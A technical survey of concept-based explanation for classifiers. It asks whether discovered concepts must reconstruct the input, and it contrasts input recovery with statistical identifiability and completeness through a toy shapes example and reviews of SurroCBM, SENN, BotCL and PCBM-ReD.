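# Must learned concepts reconstruct the data? Coverage and identifiability in concept-based explanation

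## Concepts, reconstruction and two meanings of identifiability

Concept-based explanation is a branch of explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make the decisions of machine-learning models understandable to people. It deals mostly with classifiers, which are models, usually neural networks, that take an input such as a photograph and return a label or a score for each possible label. A neural network computes its output through many layers of arithmetic, and nobody can read the reason for a decision directly from those numbers. Concept-based methods describe the decision using a small set of properties that a person can recognise, such as an object's shape or colour.

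Many other methods explain a model's output in terms of the raw input. A saliency map, for example, marks the pixels that contributed most to the output. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, illustrate the weakness of this approach with a picture of a red sports car that a classifier has tagged as "positive". The map highlights pixels of the car but, unlike an explanation that uses concepts, does not show whether the classifier responded to a car, to the colour red or to sportiness.

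### Concepts and where they come from

A concept is a property that has a value for each input and that an explanation uses as a unit. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka et al., 2026) defines a concept as a function from inputs to numbers between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). Other researchers define it as a direction in a network's internal activations, or as a hidden variable in a model that generates data. Those definitions also give every input a value, though not always one between 0 and 1. The concept map is the function that computes all of an input's concept values.

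A small collection of drawings can illustrate most of what follows. Each drawing shows one figure on a white background. The figure is a square or a circle, either red or blue, and the four combinations are equally common. Two concepts describe the drawings, shape (1 for a square, 0 for a circle) and colour (1 for red, 0 for blue). The concept map turns a red square into (1, 1) and a blue square into (1, 0). If a classifier accepts only red squares, a concept-based explanation can give its exact rule, which is to accept a drawing when both values are 1.

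Some researchers build the concepts into the model. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), a concept map first computes the concept values, and a second function, the head, computes the prediction from those values alone. One of the models grades knee arthritis from X-rays through ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and joint-space narrowing. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can correct that value and see how the grade changes. The bottleneck did little harm to accuracy. On the X-rays, the best versions had a root-mean-square error of 0.418, against 0.441 for an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, the best version misidentified 19.9% of the birds, against 17.5% for an ordinary network.

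Other researchers explain a finished classifier without changing it, which is known as post-hoc explanation. They either look for concepts in its internal representation, meaning the numbers that one of its layers computes for an input, or train a surrogate model, a transparent model that imitates the classifier. The head of a bottleneck receives only the concept values, but a finished classifier may use information that the chosen concepts leave out, or may hold a concept in a form that is hard to extract. When Koh and colleagues used a linear function to predict the bird attributes from an ordinary network, they got 9.3% of them wrong, compared with about 3% for their bottleneck models.

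Concepts also differ in how they are chosen. For labelled concepts, people decide on a list and annotate examples, which is expensive, and the list may not suit the classifier. Discovered concepts are learned without concept labels, so, as *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) points out, the model's users have to work out what they mean. Both kinds occur in built-in models and in post-hoc explanation.

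No annotator chooses discovered concepts, so the training objective has to determine what the set contains. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018), an early proposal for building discovered concepts into a classifier, proposes, among other criteria, that the concepts should "preserve relevant information" about the input. To meet this criterion, it trains the concept map as part of an autoencoder.

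### Autoencoders and reconstruction error

An autoencoder consists of two functions that a researcher trains together. The encoder turns an input into a list of numbers, usually a shorter one, and the decoder tries to rebuild the input from that list. When the encoder is a concept map $C$ and the decoder is $D$, training adjusts both to reduce the reconstruction error, the average distance between the original and the rebuilt version. The usual choice is the squared distance over the $n$ training inputs:

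$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert x_i - D(C(x_i))\rVert^2$$

Kůr and colleagues take the square root of such an average, which puts the error back on the scale of the data.

The drawings illustrate the measure. Suppose the square covers 1,000 pixels and the circle, the largest that fits inside it, covers about 785. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue intensity between 0 and 1. A decoder given both concepts can redraw every picture exactly, so the error is zero. If it is given only colour, its best option is the average of a square and a circle in that colour. This is wrong only at the square's corners, and the squared error is about 107 per drawing. If it is given only shape, it has to fill the figure with a purple halfway between red and blue, and the error is about 446. With no concepts, the error is about 527.

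Coverage is the amount of variation in the data that a concept set retains. By these figures, colour alone covers about 80% of the variation and shape alone about 15%. Colour covers more because it changes more pixels, regardless of how much a classifier depends on each property. For example, a classifier that accepts only red squares needs both colour and shape.

Concept-based methods can reconstruct either the image or a network's internal representation of it. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes a model whose decoder produces an image, while in the post-hoc methods that Kůr and colleagues analyse, the decoder reconstructs the internal representation. Concepts that reconstruct the representation well may not be enough to reconstruct the image. Suppose a network learned to tell squares from circles and one of its layers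 retains no information about colour. The single concept "shape" could then reconstruct that layer perfectly, but not the colour of the drawing.

### The variational autoencoder

Many concept-discovery methods use the variational autoencoder, a probabilistic version of the autoencoder. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced it. The encoder maps an input $x$ to a probability distribution over lists of values, $q(z|x)$, instead of a single list $z$. The decoder maps a list $z$ to a distribution over inputs, $p(x|z)$. A third distribution, the prior $p(z)$, describes how the values should be spread before any input is seen. A common choice is a standard normal distribution for each value.

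Ideally one would train the model to make the observed data as probable as possible, that is, to maximise $\log p(x)$. This requires averaging over every possible $z$, which is usually out of reach. Kingma and Welling therefore maximise a quantity that can never exceed it, the variational bound:

$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] \;-\; D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

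The first term is the expected log-likelihood of the input under the decoder, averaged over concept values drawn from the encoder. If the decoder's distribution is a Gaussian with fixed variance $\sigma^2$ around its reconstruction $D(z)$, the log-likelihood equals $-\lVert x-D(z)\rVert^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant, so a higher likelihood means a lower squared error. The second term subtracts the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the encoder's concept distribution from the prior, which measures how far the first distribution is from the second and is zero only when they coincide. The bound is lower than $\log p(x)$ by another such divergence, between the encoder's distribution and the distribution over $z$ that the model implies for that input.

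The two terms conflict because encoding information about the input improves the first but worsens the second. If the encoder returned the prior for every input, the second term would be zero, but the values would carry no information about the input and the decoder could not use them to reconstruct it.

For the drawings, suppose the prior treats each concept as a fair coin. Recording a fair yes-or-no property exactly then lowers the bound by $\log 2$, about 0.69. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, recording shape in addition to colour removes a squared error of 107 and raises the first term by about 54, so the bound increases. Now add a one-pixel black dot to a random half of the drawings. Leaving the dot out adds a squared error of 0.75, which lowers the first term by 0.375. This is less than 0.69, so the bound is higher when the concept map ignores the dot. Training on the variational bound therefore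 encourages reconstruction but does not require it to be exact.

### Two meanings of "identifiability"

Research on concept discovery uses "identifiability" for two different properties. *SurroCBM* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which presents a method that trains surrogate models on discovered concepts, uses it to mean that the data can be recovered from their concept values. A plainer name for this is input recovery. In its exact form, some decoder $D$ satisfies $D(C(x)) = x$ for every input $x$ in the data, so the concept map $C$ must give different inputs different values.

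The other meaning comes from statistics, where a model is statistically identifiable if no two settings of its parameters produce the same distribution of observations, so unlimited data would be enough to determine the right setting. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, apply this definition to hidden concepts that are assumed to generate the observed data. A model in a given class is identifiable if every other model in the class that produces the same data distribution is equivalent to it, apart from harmless changes such as listing the concepts in another order. Data and assumptions together then determine the concepts, up to such changes.

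What counts as trivial varies somewhat:

- Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, require the discovered values to match the components that generated the images, except for order and scale.
- Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, also permit each concept to undergo a transformation of its own, provided that it does not mix with the others.
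- *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) deals with sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a network's activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. Its definition requires independent training runs on unlimited data to arrive at approximately the same dictionary and values, up to order and sign.

The last of these is a weaker requirement, since two runs can agree on concepts that match nothing in the process that generated the data. The stronger requirements still cannot be met without it, because runs that disagree cannot all have found the true concepts.

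A concept set can have either property without the other, as the drawings (without the dot) illustrate. Colour can be replaced with a concept called "match", which is 1 for a red square or a blue circle and 0 otherwise. Shape and match together still recover every drawing. For example, if shape is 1 and match is 0, the figure must be a blue square. The reconstruction error is zero, as it is for shape and colour. Requiring the concepts to be statistically independent does not rule out the new pair, because each pair behaves like two separate fair coins, and the variational bound is the same for both. The input can therefore be recovered, but the answer is not unique, and a person would find shape and match much harder to use. Theorems that guarantee a unique answer need further assumptions about how the data arise.

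The opposite case allows only one concept with two values, chosen to minimise reconstruction error. Colour gives an error of 107, compared with 446 for shape and 500 for match, and no other division of the four drawings into two groups comes close to colour. Every training run that reaches the minimum will therefore find colour, though runs may differ in which colour they number 1. The concept is uniquely determined apart from this numbering, but it does not distinguish squares from circles.

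The distinction also matters when researchers edit concepts. Squires and Ravikumar note that researchers usually want an invertible concept map so that they can translate an edit to a concept into an edit to the network's activations. They also note that the same sparse autoencoder, trained from different random starting points, can produce very different concept maps. The same edit to "concept 5" then affects the network differently.

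### Completeness, and the question at issue

A third property, completeness, is the degree to which a particular model's outputs can be recovered from the concept values. The concept "colour" alone is complete for a classifier that accepts red drawings and rejects blue ones, even though it cannot reconstruct the drawings. It is not complete for the classifier that accepts only red squares.

The question is whether learned concepts must retain enough information to reconstruct the data if they are to be used to explain classifiers, especially unseen classifiers, which played no part in learning the concepts. Pan and colleagues hold that concepts meant for unseen classifiers should make it possible to recover the input. A second view is that concepts need to keep only the information the prediction uses. This view builds on the notion of completeness proposed in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based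 Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019). A third view, which draws on work such as that of Leemann and colleagues, is that reconstruction does not determine which concepts a method learns, so a reliable explanation needs some other guarantee.

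## The case for requiring concepts to recover the input

A hospital might use one network to find fractures in its X-rays and another to grade arthritis, then buy a third a year later. To explain all of them, its staff could learn a new set of concepts for each network, or a single set for every network, including those added later. Pan and colleagues' method, SurroCBM, learns a single set, which is why they require the concepts to recover the input.

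They argue that concepts meant to explain unseen classifiers should cover every aspect of the data, so a decoder must be able to recover the data from them. Nobody knows in advance which property a future classifier will use. If the concept map drops colour and a later classifier depends on colour, no explanation built from the concept values can describe that classifier correctly. If a decoder can rebuild the image exactly, the concept values still contain, in some form, everything a classifier could have found in the image, so there is no need to guess which properties to keep.

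A single set of concepts also makes classifiers easier to compare, because a user can see when two of them depend on the same property. This is one of Pan and colleagues' stated aims. They say earlier researchers either looked for concepts that describe a dataset or used given concepts to explain a classifier, and that these goals need different concepts. A description of a dataset includes properties that no classifier uses, and any one classifier may ignore most of what varies in the data.

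The argument applies only if the concept map stays fixed. If staff relearn the concepts for each new classifier, the concepts need to capture only the properties that classifier uses. However, this requires another round of training each time, and explanations for the old and new classifiers may not use the same concepts.

*Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* bases a similar requirement on trust. It proposes that concepts learned without labels should capture the key features of the input, support accurate predictions and correspond to things that people understand. By its reasoning, people cannot rely on concepts that misrepresent the input to make or explain predictions, so representing the input is necessary but not sufficient. This requirement is looser than full recovery, since "key features" leaves room for omissions. It also does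 not depend on unseen classifiers, though the argument that does has the advantage that it can be made exact.

### An exact version of the argument

Pan and colleagues give no proof, but a short one is available. Let $X$ be the set of inputs in the data, $C$ the concept map and $f$ a classifier that gives each input one of two or more labels. The concepts can reproduce $f$ exactly if some head $h$ satisfies

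$$f(x) = h(C(x)) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } X.$$

A classifier $f$ factors through $C$ if its output can be computed from the concept values alone. The claim is that every classifier on $X$ factors through $C$ if and only if $C$ is one-to-one on $X$, meaning no two different inputs have the same concept values.

Suppose first that $C$ is one-to-one, so each list of concept values that occurs in the data comes from exactly one input. Then, for any $f$, the head can map each list to the label that $f$ gives the corresponding input, so $h(C(x)) = f(x)$ for every input $x$.

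Now suppose that $C$ is not one-to-one, so two different inputs $a$ and $b$ have the same concept values. Choose a classifier that gives one label to $a$ and a different label to every other input. Any head receives the same values for $a$ and $b$, so it returns the same label for both and gets at least one wrong. This classifier therefore does not factor through $C$, which completes the proof.

The lookup step in the first half of the proof is a decoder, so a concept map is one-to-one exactly when it allows input recovery. Concepts can therefore reproduce every possible classifier exactly when a decoder can recover every input from them.

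The four drawings from the previous section show how much a missing concept limits the classifiers a head can implement. A yes-or-no classifier gives each drawing one of two answers, so there are $2^4 = 16$ such classifiers. A head must give the same answer to all drawings with the same concept values, but its answers for different sets of values can vary independently. If the concept map sorts the drawings into $k$ groups with distinct values, the concepts therefore support $2^k$ of the 16 classifiers.

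| Concepts | Groups of drawings | Classifiers supported, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 |
| Shape | 2 | 4 |
| Shape, with colour recorded for squares only | 3 | 8 |
| Shape and colour | 4 | 16 |

With shape alone, the four possible classifiers accept everything, nothing, only the squares or only the circles. None of them accepts only red squares. A head that receives only shape can match the red-square classifier on at most three drawings out of four, for example by rejecting every drawing. Merging any two groups halves the number of classifiers that the concepts support, however large the dataset.

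Similar reasoning applies inside a single network. *Concept Bottleneck Model with Zero Performance Loss* (Wang et al., 2025) uses an invertible map from a trained model's internal representation to concepts, which leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Kůr and colleagues prove that exactly reconstructing a network's internal representation leaves no completeness error for that network. In both cases the classifier is known in advance.

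The proof covers every possible classifier, including one that singles out a particular photograph, and a smaller family of classifiers may not need full recovery of the input. The proof also guarantees only that a head exists. For example, a single concept that gives every image in a collection its own serial number is one-to-one, and a large enough lookup table could rebuild the images from it, but "the classifier accepts images 12, 305 and 3,017" doesn't explain the classifier's decisions. A usable method therefore needs requirements beyond recovery, and most of SurroCBM's components serve to impose them.

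### How SurroCBM works

SurroCBM explains black-box classifiers, meaning classifiers whose outputs a researcher can observe but whose workings are hidden or too complicated to follow. It needs a collection of inputs and the classifiers' answers to them, but no concept labels. The researcher decides how many concepts there are. Besides a concept map and a decoder, the surrogate model has two parts:

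- The explanation mask is a grid of ones and zeros, with a row for each concept and a column for each classifier. A one passes the concept's value on to that classifier's tree, and a zero blocks it.
- A soft decision tree for each classifier turns the values that pass the mask into a prediction. Each node computes a weighted sum of the values and converts it into a probability of taking one branch or the other.

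The mask and the trees together form the head. To explain a classifier in general, a user looks at which concepts have a one in its column. To explain its decision on one input, the user follows that input's values for those concepts through the tree.

The user finds out what a concept means by changing its value, keeping the others constant and looking at how the decoded image changes. The decoder is therefore useful even to someone who does not care about unseen classifiers.

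Pan and colleagues train all four parts together by minimising a weighted sum of three losses:

$$\min_{\phi,\theta,\gamma,m}\; L_I + \lambda_1 L_F + \lambda_2 L_E$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the weights of the concept map, $\theta$ for those of the decoder and $\gamma$ for those of the trees, while $m$ is the mask. The numbers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the relative importance of the losses.

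**The identifiability loss**, $L_I$, encourages input recovery. The paper defines it as the variational bound, which training should maximise. But the overall objective minimises $L_I$, so the formula needs a minus sign in front. As printed, it would reward bad reconstructions. This is presumably a slip in the write-up, because the trained decoder produces recognisable digits.

**The fidelity loss**, $L_F$, is the distance between the surrogate's prediction and the black-box classifier's output for the same input. Minimizing it favors concept maps that keep the information the training classifiers use, even when that information affects few pixels.

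**The explainability loss**, $L_E$, has three terms. Writing $\Omega(\gamma)$ for the complexity of the trees, it is

$$L_E = D_{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big) + \lambda_3 \sum_{j,k} m_{j,k}^2 + \lambda_4\,\Omega(\gamma)$$

The divergence in the first term is the total correlation of the concepts. It compares how the concept values occur together across the dataset with how they would occur if they were independent, and it is zero only when they are independent. The middle term penalises the sum of the squared mask entries, which equals the number of ones because every entry is one or zero. The last term favours small trees.

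These penalties can conflict. Suppose that 80% of the drawings are red squares or blue circles, in equal numbers, and that the other 20% are blue squares or red circles, also in equal numbers. The total correlation of shape and colour is then about 0.19. The concept "match" from the previous section, which is 1 for red squares and blue circles, is independent of shape, so the total correlation of shape and match is zero. Both pairs recover every drawing, but minimising total correlation alone would favour shape and match, the pair that people find harder to use.

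The mask penalty favours colour over match with some sets of classifiers. Suppose one classifier accepts red drawings, another accepts squares and a third accepts red squares. With shape and colour as the concepts, the mask needs four entries equal to 1, one for each of the first two classifiers and two for the third. With shape and match it needs five, because a tree can identify red drawings only by combining both concepts. The result also depends on the weights $\lambda$, for which Pan and colleagues report no values.

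### Training on generated images

A surrogate trained on too few examples can imitate a classifier poorly, so Pan and colleagues use the decoder to generate more. For a given classifier, they choose values for the concepts that its mask column selects, and a user can steer this choice towards cases of interest. They draw the other concept values at random, decode all the values into an image, and train the surrogate on that image with the black-box classifier's output as the target. They pair each choice of relevant values with several random draws of the others, which should teach the surrogate which changes don't affect the classifier's output.

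The extra images can improve the trees, but they are a poor way to discover missing concepts. The decoder can vary an image only in ways that the concept values control. If the concept map ignores stroke thickness, for example, changing the concept values will not systematically make the digits thinner or thicker, so the new images will not reveal that a classifier responds to thickness.

### Explaining a classifier that arrives later

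When a new classifier arrives, Pan and colleagues freeze the concept map, the decoder and everything they have learned about the earlier classifiers. They train only a new tree and a new mask column, which has just six entries if there are six concepts. This training can't change the identifiability loss or the total correlation, so they only have to balance imitating the new classifier closely against using few concepts and a small tree.

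Because the concept map is frozen, the new tree cannot use information the map has discarded. Suppose the original training set contained only a classifier that accepts squares. Without a decoder, the concept map could satisfy the fidelity loss by keeping only shape. If a classifier that accepts red drawings is then added, and the four drawings are equally common, a tree based only on shape will be right half the time, whatever rules it learns. If training had also required the concepts to reconstruct the drawings, they would contain colour, and the new mask column could select it.

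Pan and colleagues call this ability compositional generalisation, since the method explains a new classifier through a new combination of familiar concepts. They claim it only for unseen classifiers whose relevant concepts the method has already found. Complete input recovery is sufficient to meet this condition but not always necessary, because the frozen concepts only have to contain what the new classifier uses. Recovering more of the input makes it more likely that they do.

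A user cannot directly check the condition beforehand. The main warning sign is a new surrogate tree that imitates its classifier badly, but this can also happen when the information is present and the tree fails to use it.

### Results on three-digit images

Pan and colleagues tested SurroCBM on TripleMNIST, a dataset of images that each combine three handwritten digits from MNIST. They used only numbers made of the digits 0, 1 and 5. There are 27 such numbers, although the paper mentions nine classes. Each image has 82 × 82 pixels, so the concept map reduces 6,724 pixel intensities to six concept values.

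Four black-box classifiers guided the training. They identified the first digit, classified the whole number as odd or even, checked whether the last two digits were the same, and computed the sum of the digits. Two other classifiers were held out as unseen cases.

| Classifier | Concepts used | Tree depth | Tree nodes | Accuracy without generated images | Accuracy with generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
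| First digit | 1 | 2 | 2 | 93.61% | 95.96% |
| Odd or even | 1 | 2 | 2 | 93.93% | 95.32% |
| Last two digits the same | 2 | 4 | 8 | 88.23% | 94.47% |
| Sum of the digits | 3 | 5 | 27 | 51.61% | 73.20% |
| Unseen classifier A | 1 | 2 | 2 | not reported | 92.01% |
| Unseen classifier B | 3 | 4 | 9 | not reported | 67.02% |

The paper does not specify whether accuracy means agreement with the black-box classifier or with the correct answer, but its discussion treats the figures as a measure of how well the surrogate imitates the classifier.

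SurroCBM does much better than guessing on all four training tasks. If all 27 numbers are equally common, always answering "odd" is right two-thirds of the time, and so is always answering that the last two digits differ. Always guessing the same first digit is right a third of the time, and always guessing 6, the most common digit sum, is right 22% of the time.

The explanations for the simpler tasks also make sense. In the task that compares the last two digits, the mask selected two concepts. When Pan and colleagues varied one, the last digit of the decoded image changed from 0 to 5 to 1. The other concept controlled the middle digit. The tree found all three cases in which the digits match, but it split the case of two fives into two regions. The researchers attributed the split to inconsistent initialisation of the tree.

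The digit sum is much harder, and Pan and colleagues attribute the low score to its ten possible values. Generated images raised accuracy by almost 22 percentage points, compared with 1 to 6 points for the other tasks, but more than a quarter of the answers were still wrong.

The three digits determine their sum, so these errors may occur because the concepts lack information about the digits. Some may also come from the tree, which has to turn concept values into a sum using weighted cuts. If the surrogate identified every digit as reliably as the first, and its errors were independent, it would get all three right about 88% of the time, well above its actual score of 73.20%. Replacing the tree with a more flexible head, while keeping the concept map frozen, would help to separate the two explanations.

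### How far the experiments support the argument

The two unseen classifiers are the only direct test of the claim that motivates input recovery. Unseen classifier A scored 92.01%, which suggests that a frozen concept can be reused for a new task. Unseen classifier B's score of 67.02% is hard to interpret because Pan and colleagues do not define either task. If B's task was to pick one of ten digit sums, 67% would be far better than guessing, but if it was a yes-or-no question and the answer was "no" for two-thirds of the images, always answering "no" would score about the same.

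Even two excellent scores would not show that reconstruction was responsible for them. Testing that would require training a second version of the model with the same classifiers but without the identifiability loss, then comparing the two versions on the same unseen tasks. Pan and colleagues report no such test. They instead compare SurroCBM with a model that keeps reconstruction but has no classifiers, a variational autoencoder with a total-correlation penalty. When they measured how much information each concept carried about each task, SurroCBM's concepts carried more. This supports using classifiers to guide concept training, but it does not show what the decoder contributed.

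They also do not report a reconstruction error, so the experiments do not show how close the concepts came to recovering the images. Six concept values are very unlikely to recover 6,724 pixels of handwriting exactly. The decoded digits are recognisable but could still have the wrong slant or stroke thickness, and an unseen classifier might depend on either.

The choice of training tasks weakens the test further. If the four training classifiers are accurate, their answers alone almost determine the number in the image. The first task gives the first digit, and subtracting it from the digit sum gives the sum of the other two. If that sum is 1 or 5, one of the two digits is 0, and whether the number is odd or even determines which. The answers don't identify the number only when the last two digits are a 1 and a 5. For example, 015 and 051 have the same first digit and the same digit sum,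 both are odd, and in both the last two digits differ.

A concept map that kept only these four answers would therefore sort the 27 numbers into 24 groups. It could support any unseen classifier that depends only on the digits, unless the classifier had to tell 015 from 051, 115 from 151, or 515 from 551. If the unseen tasks concerned digits, as the training tasks did, concepts learned without reconstruction might have handled them about as well as concepts learned with it.

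A more telling experiment would use an unseen classifier that responds to something the training classifiers ignore, such as the slant of the writing. The versions of the model with and without a decoder should differ here, because training would favor keeping slant in the concepts only if there were a decoder and slant improved the reconstruction enough. A clear gap between the two versions would be direct evidence for Pan and colleagues' position.

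No such test seems to have followed. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann et al., 2026) reviews more than 100 works on concept bottleneck models without citing SurroCBM. It also describes a weaker requirement, that a bottleneck's concepts capture all the information the input contains about the label.

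## How concept models are trained to reconstruct their inputs

Before Pan and colleagues, researchers had been attaching decoders to concept maps since at least 2018, usually for reasons unrelated to unseen classifiers. Their designs differ in what the decoder receives, what it has to rebuild and how much the reconstruction counts during training. These differences matter because a decoder may rebuild an image from information that the user of an explanation never sees.

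### Adding a decoder to a classifier

*Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* uses the name "fidelity" for its requirement that concepts preserve relevant information. It also asks that a few non-overlapping concepts be enough to describe an input, and that people can understand each concept immediately. Its model, the self-explaining neural network or SENN, scores a label by multiplying each concept value by a weight and adding the results:

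$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\theta_i(x)\,C_i(x)$$

A second network computes the weights $\theta_i$ from the input, so a concept can count towards a label in one image and against it in another. Training minimises

$$L_y(f(x),y)+\lambda L_\theta(f)+\xi L_h\big(x,D(C(x))\big)$$

Here $L_y$ is the classification error and $L_h$ is the error in reconstructing the input itself. The middle term keeps the weights stable by penalizing the difference between how the score changes when the input changes slightly and how it would change if the weights stayed constant. SENN also encourages sparse concept values, so that different concepts respond to different inputs.

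The decoder does not ensure that the concept values contain everything the prediction uses, because the weights depend on the whole image and can bring in information that the concepts lack. The stability penalty discourages this but does not rule it out. Training may also do little to enforce reconstruction, since the paper's appendix sets $\xi$ to only 0.00002. However, the appendix describes $\xi$ as the strength of a sparsity penalty, and the paper reports no reconstruction error.

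On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, SENN's concepts mostly represented dominant colours and patterns such as stripes. It misclassified one deer as a ship, apparently because the background was blue. Reconstruction error tends to favour colour, as it did for the four drawings. However, the SENN paper does not compare these concepts with ones learned without a decoder, so the decoder may not be the reason they represent colours and patterns.

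In SENN the prediction passes through the concepts. Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts*, instead leave an ordinary classifier $f$ to make the prediction and learn the concepts alongside it. One extra layer turns the classifier's internal representation into concept values. These go to a decoder and to a small head $s$, which makes its own prediction. The loss has three parts:

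$$L_C(y,f(x))+\alpha L_R\big(x,D(C(x))\big)+\beta L_F\big(f(x),s(C(x))\big)$$

The first loss is the main classifier's error, the second is the image's reconstruction error, and the third penalises the head for disagreeing with the main classifier. Sarkar and colleagues call the third a fidelity loss, as Pan and colleagues do, so "fidelity" here means agreement with a classifier rather than information about the input.

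Sarkar and colleagues argue that the decoder makes the concepts "sufficient" by forcing them to capture all the information in the image. That is difficult with the ten concept values they use for CIFAR-10, where each image has 3,072 colour intensities. They mostly measure completeness instead. The head agreed with the main classifier on 99.11% of CIFAR-10 images. With 100 concepts, it agreed on 90.22% of images from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

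They also trained the CIFAR-10 model without its decoder, a kind of comparison missing from the SurroCBM experiments. They judged the result by looking at the images that activated each concept most. These images had something recognisable in common when the model was trained with the decoder. Removing it made them hard to interpret, though the classifier became slightly more accurate. This suggests that reconstruction can help produce coherent concepts, but the evidence consists of example images from one dataset. The comparison also does not test whether the concepts retain the information another classifier would need.

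### The problem of position

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, question whether concepts should be able to rebuild a natural image. Their model, BotCL, searches the image for each concept and summarises the result as one value between 0 and 1. A linear head makes the prediction from these values alone. Training combines a classification loss, terms that encourage consistent, distinct and nearly binary concepts, and one of two additional losses.

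The first is the image's reconstruction error. The second is a contrastive loss, which compares images in pairs. Let $t$ and $t'$ be the concept values of two images, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, and let $\sigma$ be the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss for the pair, apart from a weight that balances the classes, is

$$-\log\sigma(t\cdot t')\ \text{ for the same class},\qquad -\log\big(1-\sigma(t\cdot t')\big)\ \text{ for different classes.}$$

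It therefore pulls the values together for images of the same class and pushes them apart for images of different classes.

Wang and colleagues recommend reconstruction only when the parts of an image have predictable positions. A handwritten 7, for instance, almost always has its sharp angle at the top right, so a decoder can draw the angle in the right place given only that it is present. A bird's head could be almost anywhere in a photograph, so its presence alone doesn't determine where to draw it.

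Suppose the figure in the four drawings can appear in any of ten equally likely, non-overlapping places. With no concepts, the lowest possible squared error is about 1,659. Recording shape and colour but not place reduces it only to about 1,607, because the decoder has to spread a faint figure over all ten places. Recording only the place reduces it to 527. If the number of concepts is limited, minimising reconstruction error therefore favours recording the place, even when the classifier depends only on shape and colour.

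The accuracy of the two versions of BotCL fits this reasoning:

| Dataset | With reconstruction | With contrastive loss | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.3% | 98.0% | 98.8% |
| 200 bird species (CUB200) | 69.3% | 74.0% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet, first 200 classes | 72.0% | 79.5% | 78.6% |
| Synthetic shapes | 78.5% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

Reconstruction had an advantage only on the digits, and it was very small. It did worst on the synthetic images, where the classes depend on which of five shapes are present and ten other shapes are distractions. A decoder has to reconstruct the distractions too, even though the classifier can ignore them.

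The contrastive loss has an advantage in this comparison because it uses the class labels a second time. Wang and colleagues remark on how much it helps, given that the classification loss already uses the same labels. But it can also make the concepts harder to reuse. The loss is lowest when all images of a class have identical concept values, so training encourages the concept map to discard differences within a class, including those a later classifier might use. The table covers only the task each model was trained for, where discarding these differences would do no harm.

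### Rebuilding an embedding instead of an image

The decoder can avoid some of the difficulty with pixels by rebuilding an internal representation. Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, do this with CLIP, a model that converts images and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings. CLIP's training places the embedding of an image close to those of captions that fit it. Their method, PCBM-ReD, has three stages:

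1. A sparse autoencoder finds recurring patterns in the image embeddings. Language models describe the images that show each pattern most strongly and turn the descriptions into candidate concepts, such as "long, pointed purple petals". They also score the candidates, and the method drops any that are not visible in images or not useful for the task.
2. A selection procedure adds one concept at a time, choosing the one that most reduces the error in rebuilding a sample of image embeddings from the concepts' text embeddings.
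3. The method writes each image embedding $I$ as a weighted sum of a few concept embeddings $c_j$ plus a residue $\epsilon$:

$$I=\sum_j w_j c_j+\epsilon$$

It then discards the residue and trains a linear head on the sum. The weights $w_j$ serve as the concept values. Because the head is linear, its score for a class is a constant plus one contribution from each concept.

Gong and colleagues reconstruct the embedding to preserve the original network's accuracy. Their model, PCBM-ReD, classified an average of 86.97% of images correctly across 11 datasets, compared with 87.38% for a linear classifier on the original embeddings. Accuracy fell most, by 1.79 percentage points, on photographs of skin tumours, which general-purpose language models may not describe in the right terms.

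Gong and colleagues tested the value of reconstruction fairly directly by replacing the selection stage, which chooses concepts for their ability to rebuild the embedding, with random sampling or clustering. Average accuracy across three datasets fell, most noticeably when the number of concepts was small. Selecting concepts for reconstruction was therefore useful for these classification tasks, even though the selection procedure itself did not use class labels.

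A further experiment tested the rebuilt embeddings with classifiers that had not been fitted to them. CLIP can classify images without labelled examples by comparing an image's embedding with the embedding of a phrase such as "This is a photo of a cat". Average accuracy across the 11 datasets was 69.69% with the original embeddings and 69.73% with the rebuilt ones. However, the tasks were not completely unseen, because the language models had screened the candidate concepts for usefulness to a particular classification problem. The reconstruction also cannot restore visual details that CLIP has already discarded.

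### Leaving the rest to remainder variables

Because a few concepts cannot describe a whole image, another approach also gives the decoder remainder variables, which encode what the concepts leave out and which nobody has to interpret.

O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, use this approach to explain a finished classifier. They call the concepts $\alpha$ and the remainder variables $\beta$. A decoder $g$ turns both into an image, and the classifier labels the image $Y$. Training maximises

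$$I(\alpha;Y)+\lambda\,\mathcal{D}\big(p(g(\alpha,\beta)),\,p(X)\big)$$

The first term is the mutual information between the concepts and the classifier's output, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Because the model treats all the variables as independent, this also measures the causal influence of $\alpha$ on the output. The second term measures how closely the generated images match the real data. For images, this term is the variational bound from the first section.

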